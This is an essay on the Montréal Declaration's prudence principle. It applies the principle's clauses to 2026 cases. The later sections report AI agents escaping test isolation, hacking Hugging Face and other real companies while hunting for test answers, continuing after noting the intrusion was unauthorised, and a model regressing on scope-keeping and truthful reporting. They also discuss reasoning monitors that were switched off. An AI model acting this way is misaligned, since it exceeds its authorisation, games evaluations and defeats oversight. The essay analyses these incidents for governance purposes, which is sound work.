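# The Montréal Declaration's prudence principle and the dangers of AI

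## What the Declaration is and where its prudence principle came from

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a charter of ten ethical principles for the people who build, sell, use and regulate AI. The principles concern well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. The Université de Montréal unveiled the Declaration on 4 December 2018 with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding body. Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, published the announcement as *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), backed the text and invited all citizens to sign it.

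Prudence is the eighth principle of the Montréal Declaration (2018). It requires everyone involved in AI development to anticipate, as far as possible, the harmful consequences of AI systems and to take appropriate measures to avoid them. Five numbered clauses add detail on dual use, open access, testing, personal data and the publication of flaws. The English edition calls it the "Caution principle" in the table of contents and the "Prudence principle" on the principle's own page. The glossary defines an "AI system" as any computing system that uses AI algorithms, whether software, a connected object or a robot, so the principle applies to a hospital's AI scheduling tool as much as to the largest chatbot.

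### Authors, addressees and force

The credits list eighteen authors, from philosophy, law, computer science, public health, design and other fields. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the Université de Montréal, led the committee that developed the text, and Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design there, led the public consultation, according to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. The eighteen include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Mila's scientific director, and Joëlle Pineau, a McGill professor who also ran Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal.

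The Montréal Declaration is addressed to any person, organisation or company that wants to take part in responsible AI development, including scientists, rule-makers, and people who want to contest a bad project or alert the public. It is also addressed to politicians, and says that citizens expect them to "anticipate the serious risks presented by AI development".

Dilhac told the House of Commons ethics committee, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, that the Declaration is not binding and is meant to guide standards, legislation and regulation. He compared it to the Helsinki Declaration, the code of ethics for medical research, which is also non-binding. He said the remaining work was to turn the principles into industrial standards and into human rights for a digital society. He also told the committee that companies must stop wanting to write the ethical principles themselves,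 or the laws that parliaments should draft.

The Montréal Declaration's undated list, *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, has 306 names. A signatory that ignored the prudence principle would break a public promise, but the Declaration gives nobody the power to penalise signatories for this.

### Four terms for the dangers of AI

The Declaration's glossary has entries for filter bubbles and the rebound effect in energy use, but none for the dangers central to later arguments about AI.

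*Dual use* is the capacity of the same research or system to serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The Declaration's English text calls it "double use". For example, a program that finds security holes in software can help the owner close them or help a thief get in. *Malicious use* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as cloning a voice to defraud a relative. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. It can cause harm even if nobody wanted it. *Catastrophic risk* is the possibility of harm as large as a pandemic or a nuclear war, up to human extinction. Malicious use could reach that scale, for instance if someone used AI to make a pathogen, and so could loss of control, but most misuse of AI causes far less harm.

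### The preliminary text of November 2017

The first version of the Declaration had no prudence principle. It consisted of a short preamble and one sentence on each of seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. A committee of nine, including Dilhac and Bengio, wrote it for a two-day forum at Montréal's Palais des congrès and presented it at the close, on 3 November 2017. The committee kept the sentences simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret and complete them through deliberation. The team reprinted this version the following June in a French-language progress report, Déclaration de Montréal (2018).

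Responsibility came closest to prudence. Its one sentence called on those who develop AI to work against the risks of these innovations, but named no specific risk or measure. The sentence on autonomy said that AI development should foster the autonomy of all human beings and responsibly control the autonomy of computer systems. The autonomy principle of December 2018 concerns people's control over their own lives and surroundings, and no longer includes the instruction to control the autonomy of machines.

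### What the workshops discussed

Between February and May 2018, the team held about fifteen workshops with more than 500 participants. Most were three-hour sessions in public libraries. Two were full-day sessions, one in Montréal and one in Québec City, where citizens met with experts and interest groups. A large majority of participants had post-secondary education and the 19-to-34 age group dominated, so the participants were not representative of Québec's population.

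The discussions took place at 45 tables, each assigned to one of five sectors: health (12 tables), smart cities and connected objects (11), education (9), justice and predictive policing (8) and work (5). Each discussion began with a short story set in Québec in 2025. Participants wrote down the ethical issues they saw in it, sorted them under the seven values and chose two or three as priorities. They then proposed measures for 2018 to 2020 and wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper announcing one of them. The organisers expected some "orphan" issues that fitted none of the seven values, and let participants propose additions to the text.

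Responsibility was a priority at 29 of the 45 tables, autonomy at 26, privacy at 25 and democracy, the lowest, at 16. Participants were already asking for precaution in general terms. One said that finding binding ways to prevent things from going wrong mattered more than knowing whom to sue afterwards. Legal provisions were the most popular remedy, with 34 tables in favour, and some participants proposed a moratorium. The Declaration that drew on their deliberations, however, has no legal force.

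### How prudence became a candidate

Section 6.4.2 of the Déclaration de Montréal progress report covers issues that might justify new principles. Its heading on trust, reliability and security raises prudence as a question, "un principe de prudence?" Participants worried that people would trust algorithms too much. One warned that because an algorithm looks scientific, people may overlook that it can be wrong. Participants also doubted whether the data behind such systems were representative and whether anyone interpreted the results correctly. To guard against blind trust and manipulation, they wanted attention to the quality of the data and the purpose of the correlations drawn from them. On security, they feared abuse, hacking, cyberattacks and invalid recommendations from the algorithms.

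The passage names only one sector, smart cities and connected objects, where it describes a dilemma between "collective fluidity" and "the vulnerability of the system". The phrase can be traced to a discussion in a Montréal public library, where eight citizens considered a story about self-driving cars. One of them asked whether someone could hack whole fleets of vehicles. The group made this one of its priorities because a centralised traffic system keeps everyone moving but also gives an attacker a single target. The participants filed the issue under "security", a principle they added because none of the seven values fitted.

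Similar worries turn up elsewhere in the report, under other headings:

| Sector | Worry about reliability, trust or security |
|---|---|
| Health | Diagnoses by algorithms that cannot see the whole patient; hacking, breakdowns and abuse of health data |
| Education | Teachers who trust AI tools blindly |
| Justice and policing | Unreliable decisions, because the algorithm treats a person as unable to change |
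| Smart cities | Hacking of centralised systems |

Health tables also proposed the most developed remedy. Eight of the twelve wanted formal evaluation of medical AI, mainly through certification by the government or an independent body, and one specified that robots should pass it in advance. The pre-market tests in the final prudence principle look much like this proposal.

It is hard to tell how widely participants shared the wish for a prudence principle. The team counted tables for each of the seven existing values, but for prudence it gave no count and said only that issues of trust came up regularly. It also called the whole analysis preliminary.

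### Catastrophe in the scenarios

The eighteen scenarios dealt with everyday services, and none concerned a catastrophe. They included a health system that warns a man that one of his statistical "twins" has depression, a robot that reports on an old woman to her family, software that tracks pupils' attention through a bracelet, and a recruiter that analyses video interviews. The gravest harms each fall on one person. In the self-driving car story, a man secretly changes his wife's car from an "altruistic" setting to an "egoistic" one, and it badly injures a cyclist who jumps in front of it. In another, a woman hacks her unfaithful partner's smart refrigerator so that it ignores his peanut allergy, and he ends up in hospital. This is clearly malicious use, but the story soon turns to its main subject, whether a judge should follow an algorithm that puts her risk of reoffending at 80 per cent.

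The organisers wrote in the same report that most people still associated AI with menacing machines able to plan to get rid of human beings, although actual experience of AI was quite ordinary. They contrasted AI with nuclear technology and genomics because its ethics concerned everyday objects. In the introduction, they considered a machine that could reflect on moral ends and conceded that it would pose a far more important problem for humanity's future than any present one, but they placed it outside the world they could anticipate in the short and medium term.

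The workshop scenarios did not raise the subject of catastrophe, so its absence from the discussions is weak evidence about what citizens feared. An online questionnaire with just over 80 respondents included a question about autonomous weapons, and there was near-consensus that no such weapon should be allowed to kill a human being. A related rule, that the decision to kill must always be made by a human, is in the Declaration's responsibility principle rather than its prudence principle.

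### From June to December 2018

Dual use is missing from the June proposal. It appears near the end of the progress report, in a list of themes that the first workshops had barely touched and that a second phase would take up from September. The list puts it under "security and integrity", along with autonomous weapons, the misuse of AI and protection against cyberattacks. By December it was the subject of the first clause of the prudence principle. It must have come from the autumn sessions or the drafters themselves, since it could not have come from the passage on trust and reliability. The second clause, on restricting access to dangerous algorithms, has at least a faint precedent in the spring, when participants warned twice that making algorithms transparent might also help hackers.

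The Declaration also kept the other candidates from June, though not all as separate principles. Environmental concerns became the sustainable development principle, and justice was split into equity and diversity, as the report had suggested. Transparency was absorbed into democratic participation, which requires decisions to be intelligible and open to justification. Knowledge was dropped as a heading, and its concern with critical thinking and propaganda moved to autonomy. The Declaration also added a solidarity principle.

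### Rules for reading the principles

The Declaration includes instructions for interpreting its principles, and these affect how much weight the prudence principle can be given. The principles have no hierarchy, although circumstances may give one more weight than another. Readers must interpret them consistently, so that conflicts do not prevent their application, and as a general rule each principle's scope ends where another's begins. A principle may have several legitimate interpretations, but they must be coherent. The Declaration also acknowledges that its principles reflect the moral and political culture of the society that produced them.

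Dilhac gave the members of Parliament an example from medicine. Privacy may count for less there than usual, provided that the use of the data improves patients' health (the well-being principle) and each patient consents (the autonomy principle).

The same method applies to prudence. Clause 5.10 calls for AI research to remain open and accessible to all, while clause 8.2 favours restricting access to some algorithms. Neither clause overrides the other, so a reader has to judge when the danger of misuse justifies limiting openness. The reading rules do not specify who decides when a developer and a critic disagree about this.

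The drafters also called the Declaration an "open guidance document", to be revised as knowledge, techniques and experience with AI change. In June 2018 they had said it would be unreasonable to present the text as final, because major innovations arrive every two to five years on average. They wanted a permanent institution to keep the cycle of deliberation and revision going.

No revised edition seems to have followed. The Montréal Declaration (2022) team announced a four-year activity report covering outreach, implementation and future priorities. The Montréal Declaration's *News about the declaration* lists a Japanese translation and a roundtable in February 2023. In July 2026 the text on the Montréal Declaration site differed from the 2018 edition in a few places, mostly in ways that look like copying errors. One clause on autonomy appeared twice, another was missing, and the preamble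 repeated a paragraph. The prudence principle was identical to the December 2018 version.

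## What the five clauses ask of a developer, and how to judge compliance

The prudence principle's general duty to anticipate and avoid harm applies to everyone from the engineer who prepares the training data to the executive who sets the launch date. It applies only "as far as possible", so it requires more of developers with more resources. Because a company with a security team and months of test results can foresee more than a student with a laptop, critics can fairly expect more from the company.

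The best evidence of whether a developer met this duty is its record from before the release, showing which misuses it considered, how it tested for them, what result would have stopped the launch and what it changed. Harm alone does not prove neglect, since nobody can foresee everything, and a careless developer may go a year without an accident.

The clauses differ in force. Developers "must" do what clauses 8.3 and 8.4 require. The mechanisms in clause 8.1 are "necessary", the restriction in clause 8.2 is "prudent", and under clause 8.5 institutions and businesses "should" publish flaws. The French edition, *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018), has the same gradation, so the differences don't come from translation. The two mildest clauses, 8.2 and 8.5, cover what to withhold and what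 to publish.

The Declaration contains no test of compliance, so critics have to infer one from the purpose of each clause:

| Clause | Duty and timing | Signs of compliance | Signs of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | Limit harmful uses of research and systems; no date given | A measured fall in a dangerous ability, or a test result that triggers tighter security | A misuse policy that has never changed a decision |
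| 8.2 | Restrict public access to dangerous algorithms; in practice, before publication | A judgement of severity and likelihood, made before release | Publication first, assessment later |
| 8.3 | Meet strict requirements and pass harmless tests; before the system reaches the market | A pass mark fixed in advance, and tests that authorities can examine | A launch despite a failed test |
| 8.4 | Prevent harmful use of user data; throughout development | Limits on what the developer keeps and who can see it | Collection without a clear purpose |
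| 8.5 | Share errors and flaws worldwide; after discovery, with no deadline | A notice detailed enough for others to look for the same flaw | Silence, even after a repair |

### Clause 8.1: limiting harmful uses

Clause 8.1 does not specify who should build the mechanisms against harmful use. It covers research as well as finished systems, so universities and funding bodies share the duty with companies.

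The Beijing company Moonshot AI has published figures for one such mechanism. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run or modify it. Moonshot made it by training an earlier model, Kimi K3, much further. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during this training. Moonshot traced the change to security-related material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

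Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals, testing both on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Each model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Within three attempts, the version without the removals succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model on 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had succeeded on 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

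The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the extra training had added 57 percentage points to the hacking score, and the filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general coding ability, and much of the hacking skill seems to come with it, since finding a bug to repair it is most of the work of exploiting it.

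Unlike Moonshot, which reduced the ability itself, OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities in place and tightened the conditions around the model. OpenAI told Axios that its internal tests in August 2026 could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In response, it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

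Both count as mechanisms under clause 8.1, which does not specify how much they must reduce harmful uses. Moonshot can show a real effort with a measured effect. The model still solves four in five of these tasks, and clause 8.2 covers whether the company should have published it.

### Clause 8.2: restricting access

The English and French versions of clause 8.2 set different conditions. In English, restriction is prudent when misuse endangers public health or safety and is highly probable. In French, it is prudent when misuse may pose a *serious* danger, and the high probability applies to the danger rather than to the misuse.

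This matters for any popular model, because once thousands of strangers can download it, some will almost certainly misuse it, if only for petty fraud. The English condition on likelihood is therefore easy to meet. The French condition is harder to meet because serious danger has to be likely. Clause 5.5, on the code that public authorities use, supports the French version, since in both languages it refers to the risk of serious danger if someone misuses the algorithm. The Declaration calls for a coherent reading, so the French text is the better guide, although a threshold of high probability works badly for rare disasters in either language.

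#### Are trained weights an "algorithm"?

Clause 8.2 concerns access to a system's "algorithm". The Montréal Declaration's glossary defines an algorithm as a method of solving problems through a finite and unambiguous series of operations, which in AI are applied to input data to achieve the desired result. An open-weight release consists mainly of weights, which are numbers the model acquired in training. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them.

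A developer could argue that clause 8.2 does not cover a trained model, because the model consists of numbers rather than operations. The glossary describes training as the process by which a system builds a "model" from data, and machine learning as programming an algorithm so that it can learn by itself. In that usage, the model is what the algorithm produces by learning.

The opposite case depends on the words "desired result". A language model turns a question into an answer through a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Without them, the chain is incomplete and the output is gibberish. The English glossary's entry on intelligibility gives this case some support, because it equates a system's "operations" with its mathematical model. The French entry gives less, because it uses *fonctionnement* (functioning) instead of *opérations*,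 the word used in the definition of an algorithm.

The clause's purpose suggests that "algorithm" should include the weights. A criminal who wants to break into a network gains little from a description of Kimi's design and a great deal from the trained model. If "algorithm" excluded weights, developers could comply by withholding the design while still publishing the trained model. A revised clause could remove the doubt by naming trained models.

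#### Openness and its exceptions

Other clauses favour publication. Moonshot could cite clause 5.10, on open research, and clause 6.7, which supports freely shared "commons algorithms" as a matter of equity.

Clause 5.5 requires public authorities to make the code of their decision-making algorithms accessible to everyone, except where misuse would bring a high risk of serious danger. Since this strict duty of openness gives way to safety, it would be odd if the milder "should" of clause 5.10 did not. The exception covers only public authorities' code, so for a private company it is only an analogy.

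Clause 5.10 also protects research, which a company can publish without releasing a product. Moonshot could have published its filtering method and test results and kept the weights on its own servers. Outside researchers would then have lacked the weights they need to study the model's inner workings, though a developer can reduce that loss by giving vetted researchers access. Clause 5.3 still requires the code of every algorithm, public or private, to be accessible to the relevant public authorities and stakeholders for verification. It makes no exception for dangerous algorithms.

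#### Was it prudent to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro?

Moonshot put the model in its apps on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company aims not to release open weights that extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's account, the model trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months, and a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 per cent on the same hacking test. If so, criminals already had a better tool for free. Moonshot also argued that open weights help defenders, especially organisations with old software that nobody else inspects.

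The model was somewhat closer to the frontier on general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model had first matched each open model's score on a broad index. A closed model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro still led all open-weight models.

But a less capable model is not necessarily less dangerous. The operator of a closed model can watch for attacks, block accounts and tighten safeguards. Baptista noted that a developer loses much of this power once the model's files have spread. When the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3 in July, it helped develop exploits without resistance, and its safeguards did not block the work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

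Moonshot's principle also sets no upper limit on danger, since every advance in closed models permits a more dangerous open one. The company's own hacking score rose from 33.3 per cent for its July model to 81 per cent for its October model. Under clause 8.2, the test is how dangerous the system is, regardless of what rivals have released.

The test is evidence of the model's skill, not of successful attacks. The model worked from source code and a hint, on flaws that were already public, and an attacker would still have to find a target that had not installed the fix. Even compressed, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, too much for almost any single consumer machine (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). That would stop a casual attacker, but not a criminal group that can rent servers. On the French wording, serious danger to public safety is plausible,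 though nobody has shown it to be highly probable.

Given that evidence, irreversibility should weigh heavily. As Constantin observed, nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, whereas a company that starts with a hosted service can publish the weights later. Moonshot published the weights twelve days after launching its hosted service. It justified publication by comparing its model with others, but clause 8.2 called for an estimate of how likely and how severe the attacks would be. Moonshot did much of what clause 8.1 requires, but less of what clause 8.2 advises.

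### Clause 8.3: testing before release

Clause 8.3 requires tests before a system reaches the market, whether its maker charges for it or gives it away. It does not cover systems that a company uses only in-house. OpenAI goes further in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. This evaluation checks whether the model behaves as its makers intend.

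Systems must meet "strict" requirements of reliability, security and integrity. The glossary defines only reliability, and its definition is lenient. A system is reliable if it does the task it was designed for in the expected way, with a probability of success between 51 and 100 per cent, which the glossary calls strictly better than chance. A medical program that is wrong 49 times in 100 would qualify. Any more demanding standard depends on how "strict" is interpreted, and the Declaration leaves open who decides that.

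OpenAI set its own safety standard for GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but dropped the release after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, named two evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether it stayed within the scope that users had authorised, and the other tested whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

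This is good evidence of compliance with the first half of clause 8.3, because the company gave up a launch over the test results. Many developers run tests, but an outsider can rarely tell whether a bad result would have changed anything. The comparison with a predecessor is weaker, because a model can improve on the last one and still be unsafe. A strict requirement also needs a fixed minimum.

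The second half of the clause requires that tests be open to the relevant public authorities and stakeholders. It is unclear in both language versions whether "open" (*ouverts*) means that officials may read the results, attend the tests or run their own. Outside testers chosen by the developer help catch mistakes, and OpenAI describes both internal and external attempts to get past GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. These tests do not replace access by the authorities, who do not need the developer's invitation.

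The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 is a clearer case of official scrutiny. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, when the model had been on sale for a week and its weights were due within four days. It came after the market launch, which is the deadline in clause 8.3, but before the release of the weights, which Moonshot could not undo. The assessment found that the safeguards failed, and Moonshot published the weights anyway. Clause 8.3 lets authorities see the tests but gives them no power to act on a bad result.

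Moonshot announced hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October that it alone had produced. Maier noted that nobody outside the company could check the scores until the weights came out. Open weights let any authority or researcher run tests, but only after the model has been released, when the results can no longer inform the decision to release it, as they should have.

Clause 8.3 also requires that tests do no harm to people's lives, quality of life, reputation or psychological integrity. The drafters may have been thinking of self-driving cars on public roads or experiments on patients. A software test caused a different kind of harm in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Seetharaman reported on 1 September. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences. The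 clause's list covers a break-in at a company only if people suffer from it. The general duty to anticipate harm covers it better, and a prudent developer would assume that a model skilled at hacking may attack the test environment too.

### Clause 8.4: personal data

Under clause 8.4, developers must guard against the misuse of user data and protect the integrity and confidentiality of personal data, meaning any data that help to identify someone directly or indirectly. The French version of the first requirement is broader. "Misuse" here translates *utilisation néfaste* (harmful use), whereas in clause 8.2 it translates *utilisation détournée* (use diverted from its purpose). A company that harms its users by exploiting their data as planned would therefore breach clause 8.4, even if nobody stole the data.

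This clause can conflict with clause 8.2. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company. If the developer withholds the weights, the hospital has to use a hosted service, and the developer then has more personal data to protect.

### Clause 8.5: publishing flaws

Public institutions and businesses should share publicly and worldwide any errors and flaws they discover. The English text extends this to "SAAD", the French abbreviation for data acquisition and archiving systems, which the translators forgot to change to "DAAS".

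The clause applies in sectors that pose a significant danger to personal integrity and social organisation. Whether it applies therefore depends on the sector, not the flaw, which suits a hospital scanner or a crime-prediction system. A general-purpose model is harder to place because people may use the same model to write birthday poems and summarise medical files. The cautious solution is to assign it to the most dangerous sector in which its developer knows people use it.

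OpenAI's explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra fits the purpose of clause 8.5 because it identified the two behaviours that had got worse, so other developers can look for them in their own models. A fuller notice would also cover how the tests worked and what in the training probably caused the decline. Other developers can also learn from Moonshot's comparison that hacking skill can grow along with general training and that filtering removes only part of that skill.

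Neither the English nor the French text contains a deadline for publishing flaws or an exception for those not yet fixed, so the clause, read alone, could support immediate publication. But the general duty to avoid harm supports waiting when the details would help attackers, and software companies commonly withhold such details until a fix is ready.

A developer can meet both duties by alerting the authorities and the people affected at once, which clause 5.4 requires anyway, and publishing the details when the repair is available or when attackers already know of the flaw. This justifies delaying publication only for as long as the repair takes. It does not justify waiting to avoid embarrassment, or withholding a flaw that nobody could exploit, such as a model's tendency to misreport its own work.

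Open weights disrupt this arrangement. The maker of a hosted model can quickly fix it for every user. Moonshot can publish a corrected Kimi, but it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old version. It may never be safe to publish the details of a flaw in such a model, so its developer has to do more of the search for flaws before release.

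## Whether the Declaration covers catastrophe and loss of control

### Rare disasters

Clause 8.2 advises restriction only when misuse is both dangerous and highly probable. It does not lower the required probability when the possible harm is larger.

Suppose developers are deciding whether to publish two AI systems. The first has an 80 per cent chance of being misused to kill ten people, so the expected number of deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the toll, is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The second has a 1 per cent chance of being misused to kill a million people, so the expected number is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Only the first system meets the condition in clause 8.2, although the second's expected toll is 1,250 times as high.

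The result depends partly on what the 1 per cent measures. If people will certainly try to misuse the second system and 1 per cent is their chance of success, the English text arguably favours restriction, because it requires only the misuse to be highly probable. The French text requires the danger to be highly probable, so 1 per cent is still too low.

A defender of clause 8.2 could question the arithmetic, because there is no record of AI-made pandemics from which to estimate such a probability. The preamble of the Montréal Declaration also warns against "the illusion that we can master the future through calculations". This is a fair warning against false precision, but it counts against clause 8.2 too, since a developer has to estimate how probable a misuse is to tell whether it is highly probable.

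The *precautionary principle* deals with this kind of ignorance. It holds that scientific uncertainty about a grave harm is no reason to delay preventing it. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which governments adopted in 1992, calls for cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle does not settle the invented case, where the probability is known, but real developers don't know the probability. The principle bars them from using the excuse that nobody has yet shown a catastrophe to be likely, which clause 8.2 comes close to offering.

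Critics of the precautionary principle object that almost any new technology could conceivably do grave harm, so a strict version would forbid nearly everything, including AI that finds security holes before criminals do. The Rio version is milder because it calls for prevention at a reasonable cost rather than a ban. The Montréal Declaration calls its principle *prudence*, while the French name for the Rio rule is *principe de précaution*. It is unclear whether the different word was meant to distance the Declaration from that rule.

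The best defense of the Declaration is that clause 8.2 is only one part of the prudence principle. Neither the general duty to take "appropriate" measures nor clause 8.1 sets a minimum probability, and a measure appropriate to ten possible deaths is hardly appropriate to a million. Clause 8.2 also describes only one case in which restriction is prudent, so restriction may still be prudent when the clause's two conditions are not met.

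This reply works well for a hosted system, because its developer has other ways to limit a rare danger. For an open-weight model, withholding the weights may be the only appropriate measure. A coherent reading favours the general duty here, but a developer who wanted to publish the weights could still cite clause 5.10 and point out that the only clause about restricting access does not apply.

### A principle about use

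Loss of control is harder to fit into the text than misuse. The prudence principle opens with the consequences of an AI system's "use", and clauses 8.1 and 8.2 concern people who use a system for bad ends. None of the five clauses mentions a system that acts outside its task, hides what it is doing or resists correction. Clause 8.3 comes closest, with its demand for "reliability, security, and integrity".

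Whether the prudence principle covers loss of control depends largely on how broadly one reads "use". In the narrow sense, people use a system when they apply it to some purpose, so an agent that abandons this purpose is no longer in use. In the broad sense, developers use a system whenever they run it, even in a test, and whatever it then does is a consequence of that use. The broad sense is more plausible because the duty falls on everyone "involved in AI development", and many of those people never apply the finished product to anything. On that reading, the principle covers loss of control, but only through its most general sentence.

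The more specific provisions are in the principles on democratic participation and responsibility. Several incidents in 2026 show how much those provisions cover.

### Agents that left their tests

Between July and September 2026, three companies acknowledged that their AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking skill.

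The most serious case was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in this on 21 July and attributed the attack to several models that were searching for the answers to a test. According to its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions and pooled their findings on an improvised message board. Of the tasks they discussed there during the incident, 93 per cent came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

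Many agents already had the right answer but continued the attack for days because they wrongly reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found it. Some noted in their reasoning that the intrusion was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part.

Anthropic's case was closer to an accident. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. The oldest of the three models involved continued after noting that its target was real, while the newest stopped when it reached that conclusion.

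Irregular, the outside firm that worked with Anthropic on these tests, had given an invented target a name that was also a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to human error and acknowledges that it affected several customers. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular.

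The break-in at Hugging Face only partly fits the definition of loss of control. OpenAI's agents clearly acted against human intentions, but it is less clear that people could not stop them. In early July, staff repaired the affected system, which also wiped the message board, but the agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. Later that month, once the company understood what was happening, it regained control by stopping the tests and locking the main model away.

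Anthropic judged its own incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That is reasonable for the runs in which the models had no good evidence that the targets were real, but less convincing for the four runs in which the oldest model identified a real company and attacked it anyway. Bengio, by contrast, called the year's incidents a preview of losing control (Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*).

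### Verification and reporting

Clause 5.7 of the Declaration comes closest to a rule against loss of control. It requires that "we" be able to verify at all times that AI systems are doing what they were programmed for and what they are used for.

A trained model can meet one half of that requirement and fail the other. Nobody programmed OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but training had rewarded similar shortcuts. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment had increased during one training run, and that the training had then reinforced this behaviour. In a loose sense, the agents were doing what training had prepared them to do. But OpenAI was using them to measure how well they could hack an assigned target, and attacking Hugging Face was plainly not part of that use. The second half of the clause therefore covers the incident, even if a developer disputes whether the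 first half does.

The clause also requires the ability to verify, and OpenAI could say that it had this ability. It had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system in place in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Some of that success may be due to hindsight, since investigators had refined their monitoring with the incident in mind. OpenAI could not verify anything with monitors that were switched off, so the words "at all times" count against it.

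Anthropic fares little better under clause 5.7. The earliest of its three incidents dates from April, but it found all three on 24 July, in records that had existed for up to three months before anyone checked them for this problem. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that its experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times. If the state proves this, it will be much harder to treat the break-in as a single lapse in verification.

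Even if verification worked perfectly, clause 5.7 would not oblige a developer to build a way of stopping the system, or to use one when the system fails verification. This matters mainly for fast systems, which leave people little time to decide what to do. The agents at Hugging Face went from their first foothold to wide access in about a day. Nothing in the Declaration is as specific as OpenAI's current expectation that its staff pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

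Clause 5.4 applies once someone discovers a problem. It requires developers to report operating errors, unexpected effects and security breaches to the relevant public authorities, to stakeholders and to those affected. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found suspicious records, identified the incidents the next day and contacted the three organisations three days later. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's response was close to what the clause requires, at least towards the victims.

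OpenAI's record on reporting is mixed. The company says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, that investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and that the incident was publicly disclosed on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contradicts this, alleging that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. Under clause 5.4, this disagreement matters less than what happened in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp what this meant. An agent that defeats its own isolation is an "unexpected or undesirable effect" under the clause, so the duty to report arose weeks before the break-in.

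OpenAI's two posts describe notices to Hugging Face, other service owners and a software supplier, but none to a public authority. California also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is true, OpenAI neglected public authorities, the first group that clause 5.4 lists.

Google confirmed its May incidents in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI laboratories not to disclose a security lapse. The four-month gap gave other developers less chance to check their own tests for the same mistake. It does not by itself prove a breach, because clause 5.4 allows private reports and the duty to report begins when the company discovers the problem.

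### Who decides and who is responsible

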